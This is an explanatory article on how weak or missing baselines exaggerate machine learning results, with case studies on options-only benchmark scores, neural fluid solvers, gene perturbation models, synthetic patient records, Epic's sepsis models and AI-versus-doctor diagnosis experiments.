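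Today's language models can beat a simple baseline on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions, and they need no special training to do it. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline of always choosing the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points. In a follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that writing out reasoning before answering raised models' options-only accuracy in about half of the cases. The written reasoning included attempts to work out the missing question.

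A high options-only score shows that the benchmark's accuracy figures should be compared with a baseline higher than chance. It doesn't prove that a model ignores the question when it can see it. The score may also reflect some knowledge of the subject, since reconstructing a question from four options requires it, whereas noticing that contradictions contain "nobody" is a trick that works only on one dataset.

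### Machine learning for fluid equations

In physics, evaluations often omit a comparison with an older method run at a sensible setting. Engineers describe the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which computers solve approximately, usually on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many papers claim that a neural network can solve these equations much faster than the standard methods.

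*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets two conditions for fairly testing whether a neural network solves an equation faster than a standard numerical method. The two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation. Papers often break the first condition by timing the network against the very precise solver that generated its training data. The network is faster but less accurate, and the solver would also be faster on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that comparing at different accuracies could make a method appear many times faster than itself.

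The review aimed to cover every paper available by April 2023 that used machine learning on a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. Of the 82 papers found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the two conditions, 2 may have done so, and 14 met both. The papers that met both tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated the main comparison from ten papers with a stronger baseline, and the standard method performed better in seven. In the most-cited paper of the sample, a network was up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 × 64 grid. When the network was compared with a different standard method on a 7 × 7 grid, its advantage fell to a factor of 7. Another network, reported as 24 times faster than the standard method, was 10 times slower than the stronger baseline. These comparisons still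 favour the networks in one respect, because they leave out the time needed to generate training data and train the networks.

McGreivy and Hakim also tested whether researchers hide unfavourable comparisons, using a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks. These networks are a popular technique for the same equations, and specialists know that they are slower than standard methods at this task. Only 5 of the papers (8%) mentioned in the abstract how the networks' speed or computing needs compared with those of standard methods, and only 7 mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 (80%) said so in the abstract. Someone who read only abstracts would therefore miss most of the unfavourable comparisons.

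The 79% figure depends on the judgement of two specialists, though they published an explanation for each paper and passed any paper they were unsure about. It covers only fluid-related equations and excludes many topics, such as weather and climate. The ten re-runs are less representative than the audit because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes.

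### Predicting the effect of switching genes on and off

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't test every gene in every kind of cell, let alone every combination of genes, so a model that predicted the results would save a lot of laboratory work. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells in the hope that these "foundation models" would learn how genes affect each other.

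*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. The test on pairs of genes used data from an experiment that activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs together. The models trained on all of the single genes and half of the pairs, and were tested on the other half, with five random splits. The main baseline adds the two genes' separate effects. If activating gene A raises another gene's activity by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for both together. It learns nothing from the pairs in the training data, yet all seven models had substantially more error.

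Two genes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, so adding up the separate effects can never predict an interaction. Biologists are especially interested in interactions, so a model could be useful for finding them even if it had more error overall. The researchers checked how well each model identified interactions, and none did better than a rule that always predicts no change. That rule can find some interactions because it predicts that the two effects disappear when combined. Among the interactions the researchers could classify, the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum.

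Another test covered predictions for single genes that were not perturbed in the models' training data. The baselines were the average result across all the training perturbations and a simple linear model, and none of the deep models consistently beat either one. The best method overall was also linear, but it was trained on data from a second experiment in which biologists perturbed genes in another type of cell. Training on the large collections of ordinary cell data helped only a little, so the right kind of data seems to have mattered more than the size of the model.

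Critics can make a model look bad by running it incorrectly, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the original developers to review their code. The developers of one model, CPA, sent a correction for what they thought was a problem. The corrected version did worse, so the paper reports the original results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also explain how the earlier papers could have reached more favourable conclusions. For instance, the linear model in one foundation model's own evaluation appears to have predicted "no change" for every gene it had not seen, which made it easy to beat.

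The main objection, from Miller and colleagues (2025), is that common error metrics can barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one (*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*). Palla explains why this can happen in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. Most genes hardly react to a perturbation, so a model that always predicts the same cell gets most values nearly right. Perturbed cells also differ from untouched ones in ways that have little to do with the particular gene, such as a general stress response, and the average of the training data already captures these shared differences.

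Miller and colleagues checked each metric with a positive control, a prediction that should score well, and a negative control, one that should score badly. A useful metric gives the two very different scores. Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, plain squared error often failed this check, while metrics that rank predictions, or give more weight to the genes that changed most, passed. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average and the linear model, and in some cases the rule that adds up effects.

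Two of the *Nature Methods* authors, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), responded in a talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*. They agree that shared shifts inflate the score of the average on one popular metric, but note that scoring only the genes that changed most cannot show when a model predicts changes in genes that did not change. Palla notes a different problem, which is that some of the new metrics need a reference or weights calculated from the dataset, so scores on different datasets, or on different splits of one dataset, are no longer directly comparable.

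*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, partly supports both sides. It tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. The correlation between predicted and actual activity across all genes was above 0.95 for most datasets, hardly differed between models, and was highest for perturbations that did almost nothing. When the comparison covered only the changes in activity, perturbations with large effects were easier to predict. PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes would respond when a new single gene or a combination of genes was perturbed. No method consistently predicted how a new type of cell would respond.

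The dispute is therefore partly about what the predictions are for. Some deep models appear to help rank the right genes near the top, which is what a laboratory needs if it wants a shortlist to test. But simple rules are still hard to beat at predicting the actual activity levels. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, concludes that "the jury is still out" on foundation models and recommends choosing metrics by the intended application.

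### Synthetic patient records

Hospitals often cannot share patient data, and one proposed solution is to share artificial records that resemble the real ones. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (Shrivastava, 2026) compares three deep-learning generators with four simple ones. The most successful simple method, SMOTE, dates from 2002 and creates a new record by picking a point between two similar real ones. Shrivastava trained standard classifiers on the artificial records and measured how well those classifiers predicted outcomes for real people.

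Shrivastava preregistered the study, publishing the hypothesis, the methods and what results would refute the hypothesis before the main runs. He reduced eight large public datasets to various sizes from 200 to 20,000 rows. Every method with settings to tune received a similar small tuning budget, and he ran each method with five random seeds. In 23 of the 24 pairings of a dataset with a deep model, the deep model did not beat the best simple method by more than the variation between seeds at any size. The exception was one model on one dataset at 500 rows, and the simple methods were ahead again at every larger size.

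Two of his predictions were wrong, and the study is more credible for reporting them. He expected the simple methods to have their biggest advantage on the smallest datasets, but one of them came first on 62% of the datasets at the three smallest sizes and on all of them from 2,000 rows upward. He also expected the ranking of the three deep models to be unstable on small datasets, but it narrowly passed the threshold he had set for stability.

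His scoring rule counts a tie as a failure for the deep model, and ties were common. In 81% of the comparisons, the gap between the two best methods was smaller than the variation between seeds, although part of this comes from two versions of SMOTE trading places. Shrivastava himself draws the narrower conclusion that there is no measurable reason to prefer a deep generator on small datasets, given that SMOTE takes 0.1 seconds and the slowest deep model 104. (Noise of this kind is common in the field. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, looked at eight prize contests, and in five of them the noise in the evaluation was larger than the gap between the winner and the top 10% of entries.)

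There are also two reasons not to choose SMOTE on this evidence alone. First, its synthetic records stay close to real ones, which partly defeats their purpose. An attacker trying to tell whether a person's record was in the training data scored 0.74 against SMOTE and 0.50 to 0.57 against the deep models, where 0.5 means no leak. Second, the pattern did not hold on four clinical datasets that were small to begin with. A deep model came first on two of them and tied for first on a third. Four datasets are too few to be conclusive, but they are closer to what a hospital would have than a random slice of a large survey is.

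### Simple baselines written by a language model

Each of these re-runs took specialists a good deal of work, and few reviewers have time to build a baseline for every paper they read. The experiment by Ellington and colleagues, mentioned earlier, was an attempt to automate that work. For each of their 36 tasks, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the published study's data and metric and asked it to write a reasonable baseline. Its script had 30 minutes to run on ordinary processors and could not use a pretrained network. They repeated this five times for each task and measured the result as follows:

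strength = (simple baseline's score − trivial predictor's score) / (deep model's score − trivial predictor's score)

A strength of 0 means the simple baseline is no better than a trivial predictor (a constant or a fixed rule), and 1 means it matches the deep model. If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the simple baseline 0.78 and the deep model 0.80, the strength is 0.28/0.30, or about 0.93. The formula has the same form as a skill score, with the deep model's result in place of a perfect one.

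The typical baseline matched or beat the published deep model on 12 of the tasks. The mean strength was 85.7%, well below the median of 95.5%, because the method failed badly on a few tasks. Six tasks had a strength below 50%, and in all six the input was a raw sequence, such as DNA, or a molecular structure, but the baselines did well on several other tasks with these kinds of input. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

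This measure also depends on the choice of baseline. In the example above, a better trivial rule that scored 0.70 would reduce the strength from 93% to 80% (0.08/0.10), even if the other two methods' scores stayed the same. A high strength is also little evidence of whether the remaining gap matters. The last two points of accuracy could be worthless in one application and the whole reason for using the model in another.

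Claude may have seen the papers or their data during its own training. Ellington and colleagues partly tested for this on nine tasks. Removing the text of the paper lowered the median strength only from 0.88 to 0.83, so the baselines don't seem to depend on the paper's ideas. Removing the training data lowered it to 0.17, which suggests that Claude was mostly learning from the data it received and not recalling answers. Two other weaknesses are that Claude's instructions often included the score it was trying to match, and that the comparison uses the deep models' published scores instead of running those models again under the same conditions.

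### Which papers get re-tested, and what happens to their successors

Ellington and colleagues list several earlier cases where simple methods did unexpectedly well. In recommendation systems, for example, simple methods could often beat six of the seven neural approaches whose results were reproducible. Varoquaux and Cheplygina report that modern neural networks did no better than an older technique at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. These examples show that the problem occurs in many fields, but not how common it is. Researchers who set out to criticise a field usually start with results that look doubtful or famous, and a re-run that confirms the original result is less interesting and less likely to be published.

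The studies above deal with this in different ways. McGreivy and Hakim tried to include every paper that met their criteria, so their 79% is more informative than their ten re-runs. Shrivastava fixed his datasets and methods in advance. Ellington and colleagues chose their tasks without looking at how the baselines performed, so their 12 out of 36 is probably the best estimate here of how often a quick, simple method matches a deep model published in a leading journal. But their sample includes only studies that released their data, and authors who release data may be more careful than average.

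Critics also decide how much effort to put into the deep models and the simple baselines. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran the gene models mostly at their default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days. Shrivastava used one laptop. More tuning might have helped the deep models, but it would also have widened the difference in computation.

A negative result applies only to the models tested, and new models appear every few months. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, a 2026 review, takes the gene experiments as evidence that size and pretraining are not enough by themselves, not that deep models cannot work. Two papers from November 2026 suggest that simple baselines remain relevant. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear method still beat every deep model tested on one of the standard datasets.

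The other paper, *OCCAM* (2026), introduces a new model, Occam, and includes four simple baselines in its own tests. Occam came first among five trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons, but in only 5 once the simple baselines were included. It was better than all of them at telling one perturbation from another in all three cell types. In one cell type, however, all five trained models had at least ten times the error of a rule that predicts the average untreated cell.

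## Clinical prediction models and what doctors already know

Hospital records reflect what doctors suspected as well as the patient's condition. If a doctor orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, someone already suspects an infection, and an antibiotic order is an even stronger sign. A model trained on such records can learn that patients with these orders often turn out to be seriously ill. It may then score well without adding anything to what the doctor already believes. The doctor's suspicion is an informed baseline that a model can match by copying it, just as a forecaster can match a market price by copying it.

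In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) separate data that come from clinicians' decisions, such as the ordering of a non-routine test, from data that come from the patient's body, such as the test's result. They cite earlier research on white blood cell counts, in which patients with an abnormal result were more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal result from a test at an unusual time. A blood test in the middle of the night often means that a clinician is worried about the patient.

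### AUROC, and predictions from hospital bills

Most of the studies below report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. For example, if two patients with an infection score 9 and 4, and three without an infection score 6, 3 and 1, then the 9 is higher than all three of those scores and the 4 is higher than two of them. The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

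Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so an AUROC quoted on its own compares a model with chance. It depends only on the order of the model's scores, so a hospital's choice of alarm threshold doesn't affect it. Tech Brew (2021) wrongly treated AUROC as the percentage of correct answers when it described a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.63 as "only correct 63% of the time".

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could make predictions from clinicians' actions. They used billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. These records list the tests, drugs and procedures that each patient received but contain no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The model used only charges from the first calendar day, along with basic facts about the patient and the admission. The researchers compared it with published models that another team had built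 from full electronic records.

| Outcome | How often it occurred | AUROC from bills | AUROC from full records | Share of the full models' gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.7% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Stay of seven days or more | 20.7% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |

The billing model did this despite some disadvantages. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had half an hour of data, while the other team's models had 24 hours.

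The two sets of models covered different patients, so the percentages are only rough. Similar scores also don't prove that the full-record models rely on the same signal. And a bill reflects the patient's condition as well as the doctor's opinion, because sicker people need more treatment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should beat the billing scores before anyone claims that it can guide decisions about individual patients, and these objections don't undermine that conclusion. They also point out that a model that uses test orders may rate a patient as high-risk because a doctor ordered a test for a dangerous condition, even after the result came back normal and the doctor ruled the condition out. A summary of what doctors collectively expect could still be very useful for planning beds and staff.

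### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model to warn of it. The model was a logistic regression, which estimates a risk from a weighted sum of inputs, and it gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotics. According to Tech Brew, Epic had also trained it to predict when doctors would bill for sepsis treatment. Tech Brew quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, as saying that it was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

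Epic's documentation for its sepsis prediction model gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine published what they described as the first independent validation, covering about 38,500 hospital stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

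Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use and had used a low threshold that flagged many patients. The threshold could explain the many false alarms but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The researchers cited what appears to be the same number as a weakness, since it is 7% of the sepsis cases. This figure is the study's closest measure of how much information the model added to what clinicians already knew. The model caught about 840 cases, so clinicians had already spotted nearly four fifths of them. The other 183 were among roughly 6,900 flagged stays, or about one in 38.

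Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same model at the same hospital on 77,582 stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they used the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated the test with earlier cut-offs. The earliest excluded all scores after the first sign that a clinician had recognised the problem, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

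| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the top row, the model gets credit for scores it produced when the patient already had sepsis. The middle row is less fair than it seems, because in 85% of the sepsis cases a clinician had ordered one of the four items before the patient met the criteria. In the bottom row, the model is no better than guessing. A flagged patient had a 5% chance of sepsis, which is the base rate.

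Some of that decline is unrelated to doctors' suspicions, because an earlier cut-off leaves less data of every kind and predicting further ahead is harder. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. If the earlier timing lowered both scores by about the same amount, only about 0.06 of Epic's drop is due to its use of clinicians' behaviour. The simple model is also a useful baseline, because its 0.60 nearly matched Epic's 0.62 without using any orders.

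Epic responded that other hospitals had published better results with the same model. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% comes from a study that used billing codes to identify patients and compared those treated before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that staff who are newly alert to sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

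### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees and is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. The new version had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90. The original version had done much worse on the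 same kind of test, which it failed.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, so its scores could not have influenced anyone's orders. The AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order, although their discussion reports no significant decline. The lactate cut-off may be the most demanding of the three, because lactate was the most common first sign of suspicion in the Michigan data.

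These high scores partly reflect which patients were in the test. In the Mass General Brigham data, 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Ranking someone with pneumonia above someone with a sprained ankle raises the AUROC, but doctors don't need a model to do it. Among patients who entered the hospital through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

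The definition of sepsis causes a deeper problem. Under Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. The model is therefore still partly predicting what doctors will do. If it flags a patient whose infection nobody ever notices, the evaluation records a false alarm, which lowers the model's score in the cases where it could help most.

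Warning times have a similar weakness, because an alert can come before the official onset but after doctors would have started treatment. At one threshold, the median alert in Dutta and colleagues' study came 3.4 hours before onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians who were shown eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before onset.

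The result also depends on whether the evaluator scores patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version both ways at three hospitals near Boston. For the patient-level test, they took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. For the prediction-level test, they checked at each hour of the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting the alert for eight hours after it sounded, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

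The other two teams got higher scores on their own versions of the hourly test, including 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. One reason may be that the hospitals near Boston had not retrained the model. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay. Most sepsis appears early (72% of their cases began within 12 hours), but this pattern can't raise a model's score when the model ranks only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time.

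### Simple models for Covid deaths and psoriasis

None of these three studies compared Epic's new version with a simple model like the one Kamran and colleagues built. Studies of other illnesses show how much such a comparison can reveal.

*Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed a 2020 paper that predicted which people would die after testing positive for SARS-CoV-2. The data covered about 29,000 people, of whom 1.83% died. The 2020 paper's deep-learning model, an autoencoder, learned what survivors looked like and treated anyone unusual as a likely death. It was right just over 90% of the time and had an AUROC of about 0.7. Predicting that everyone would survive would have been right 98% of the time, just as always predicting no tornado would have been more accurate than Finley's tornado forecasts.

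The original paper included simple models, but they were not adjusted for the rarity of deaths. Wolfrath and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that gave each death about 54 times the weight of a survival, so that the two outcomes counted equally overall. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 and caught about one and a half times as many deaths as the autoencoder, with slightly lower accuracy. A second simple model, which allows curved relationships, did about as well. The weighting probably explains more of the extra deaths caught than of the better AUROC, since it mainly raises everyone's estimated risk and has less effect on how patients rank. It also makes the estimated risks far too high, so a doctor could not read them as probabilities.

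This was the paper's clearest example of a simple model doing better. In a study of deaths after stomach surgery, the published model still did slightly better than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.75.

*Longitudinal DLQI trajectory patterns and early risk updating in telepharmacy-monitored psoriasis* (Mercadal-Orfila, Salvador-Pareja and colleagues, 2026) compared methods ranging from a one-line rule to large collections of decision trees. Spanish hospital pharmacists had followed people with psoriasis, a skin disease, using a questionnaire that rates the disease's effect on daily life from 0 to 30. The task was to predict which patients would improve by at least four points in six months, as 70 of the 168 did.

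| Method | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: improves if the starting score is 4 or more | 0.791 | 0.246 |
| Logistic regression on the starting score | 0.923 | 0.130 |
| Logistic regression on the starting score and 15 other facts | 0.823 | 0.177 |
| ExtraTrees | 0.780 | 0.215 |
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.170 |
| LightGBM | 0.900 | 0.128 |
| XGBoost | 0.903 | 0.127 |

The one-number model, which uses a standard formula, ranked patients at least as well as any of the tree-based methods in the last four rows. XGBoost and LightGBM had very slightly better Brier scores. Predicting the base rate of 41.7% for every patient would score 0.243, and XGBoost, LightGBM and the one-number model all cut that error by nearly half. The one-line rule scores slightly worse than the base rate because it can only predict 0% or 100%.

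The starting score predicts improvement so well partly because patients with higher scores have more room to improve. Someone who starts at 3 can't improve by four points. Among patients who started at 4 or more, the model using only the starting score had a lower AUROC of 0.806. The starting score plays a role here similar to that of each person's own average in the mood studies.

New information improved prediction more than a more complicated method did. The starting score predicted which of 143 patients would have almost no remaining burden at six months (a score of 0 or 1) with an AUROC of 0.641, while the score after one month reached 0.753. A random forest that used early scores and many other variables reached only 0.682. The study is small, and its tree methods used default settings, so tuning might have improved their results.

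### Decision curves

An AUROC doesn't say whether anyone should act on a model's alerts. Decision curves address this by comparing the model with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. They start from the lowest risk at which a doctor would treat a patient, called the threshold probability, *t*. A doctor who would treat at a 5% risk accepts 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so one false alarm costs 1/19 as much as one caught case is worth. For *N* patients,

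net benefit = (cases caught / *N*) − (false alarms / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 2.9% of patients had sepsis. At an alert score of 9, the second version of Epic's sepsis model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and falsely flagged 19.3% of the other patients. In 1,000 patients, that is about 24 of the 29 cases caught and 187 false alarms. The table uses these figures to give the net benefit per 1,000 patients.

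| Lowest risk worth treating | Follow the model | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23.0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| 2% | 20.1 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 14.0 | −22.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.1 | −78.9 | 0 |
| 20% | −23.0 | −213.8 | 0 |

If "treatment" is a quick look at the patient, a very low threshold makes sense, and it may be best to check everyone. If it is a drug with serious side effects, the threshold is higher, and it may be best to ignore the model. The model beats both policies at thresholds from about 0.6% to 11%. This table keeps the alert score at 9, whereas a full decision curve would adjust it for each threshold. Dutta and colleagues' own curves similarly showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms matter little.

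Without the model, a hospital would treat the patients whom doctors already suspect, rather than everyone or no one. Suppose doctors would have caught 20 of those 24 cases anyway (an invented figure). The model then adds 4 cases and up to 187 false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit could be as low as 4 − 187/19, or about −6, instead of 14. A model can therefore do better than both treating everyone and treating no one, but still make care worse when a hospital adds it to its doctors' judgement.

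### What records cannot show

Kamran and colleagues' strictest test gives no credit to an alert that sounds ten minutes after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a culture. But the antibiotics may still be hours away, and the alert could prompt a pharmacist to prepare them sooner. It could also be one more interruption on a busy ward. A randomised trial can test whether such alerts help, but past records can't settle the question because they don't show what would have happened to the same patient without the alert.

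MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran such a trial with the original version of Epic's alert on 598 patients with sepsis in its emergency department. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. So the model may have sped up care in Cleveland even if, as in Michigan, it mostly repeated what doctors suspected. However, the alert also went automatically to a pharmacist, and the trial can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of involving another person.

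The same review describes a trial of a different model at a Thai hospital, where the gain was smaller. The share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

Evidence on deaths is weaker. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another alert, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient visits. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on quickly. They may have responded faster when the diagnosis was clear or the ward was quiet, and those patients might have done better than the others even without an alert.

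## Experiments that compare AI with experts and with existing tools

Hospital records show a doctor's judgement only indirectly, through the tests and drugs the doctor ordered. In an experiment, researchers can measure it directly by giving doctors and an AI system the same cases and scoring both. The doctors' score is an expert baseline. Unlike a base rate, it depends heavily on the rules of the test, which may make the same doctors do much better or worse on the same cases.

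### How an expert baseline is made

Researchers have to decide which experts to include, what the experts may look up, how long they have, and whether they work alone or together. A generalist is easier to outperform on a rare disease than a specialist is, and a doctor is easier to outperform when given ten minutes and no books than when given a day and access to a library.

The number of experts per case matters too. The newsletter article *cancer in the crosshairs* describes an older study of an AI system that read mammograms from the United States and the United Kingdom. A single radiologist had checked each American image, and the AI's advantage over that baseline was 9.4% on missed cancers and 5.7% on false alarms. Two radiologists typically check each British image, and the AI's advantage there was only 2.7% and 1.2%. The patients also differed, so the second radiologist may not explain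 all of the change.

Averaging several experts' estimates reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. Suppose six doctors predict how many months their patients will live. Each doctor's guesses are four months too low on average and vary around that level, independently of the other doctors' guesses, with a standard deviation of six months. One doctor's average squared error is 4² + 6² = 52. For the average of all six it is 4² + 6²/6 = 22, and adding more doctors cannot bring it below 16.

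*A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues, 2026) reports a shared error of this kind. Six neurosurgeons, working alone from the same information, predicted how long about 350 patients would live after radiation treatment for tumours that had spread to the brain. All six tended to predict too short a survival. The errors of a statistical model built with an expert's help were less one-sided, although it also failed to predict which patients would live unexpectedly long. In the invented example, adding four months to every prediction would remove the shared error completely. A model that beats uncorrected experts may therefore have learned little more than a correction anyone could make from past results.

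Readers can judge an expert baseline only if they know how it was made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI's test or, if there is no human baseline, explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the whole standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

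### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In 2025, Microsoft reported that its AI system, MAI-DxO, was four times as accurate as doctors on difficult cases. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for tests the case doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis.

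MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work.

The human baseline came from 21 generalists in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same interface and attempted as many as they could of the 56 most recent cases, with no time limit. On average, they each completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes per case.

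| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a cost limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no cost limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI scores cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' score covers only 56 of them. This doesn't exaggerate the gap between AI and doctors, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set.

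In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the doctors could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, as they would in normal practice. They also thought that 21 doctors were too few to support broad conclusions, and that the journal's cases were too unusual to represent ordinary medicine.

Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using outside references because the cases are online, and a search might have turned up the answer. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, and some search engines show AI-written summaries. They acknowledged that doctors in practice use such tools and refer difficult patients to specialists, and called their human score a "first-order approximation".

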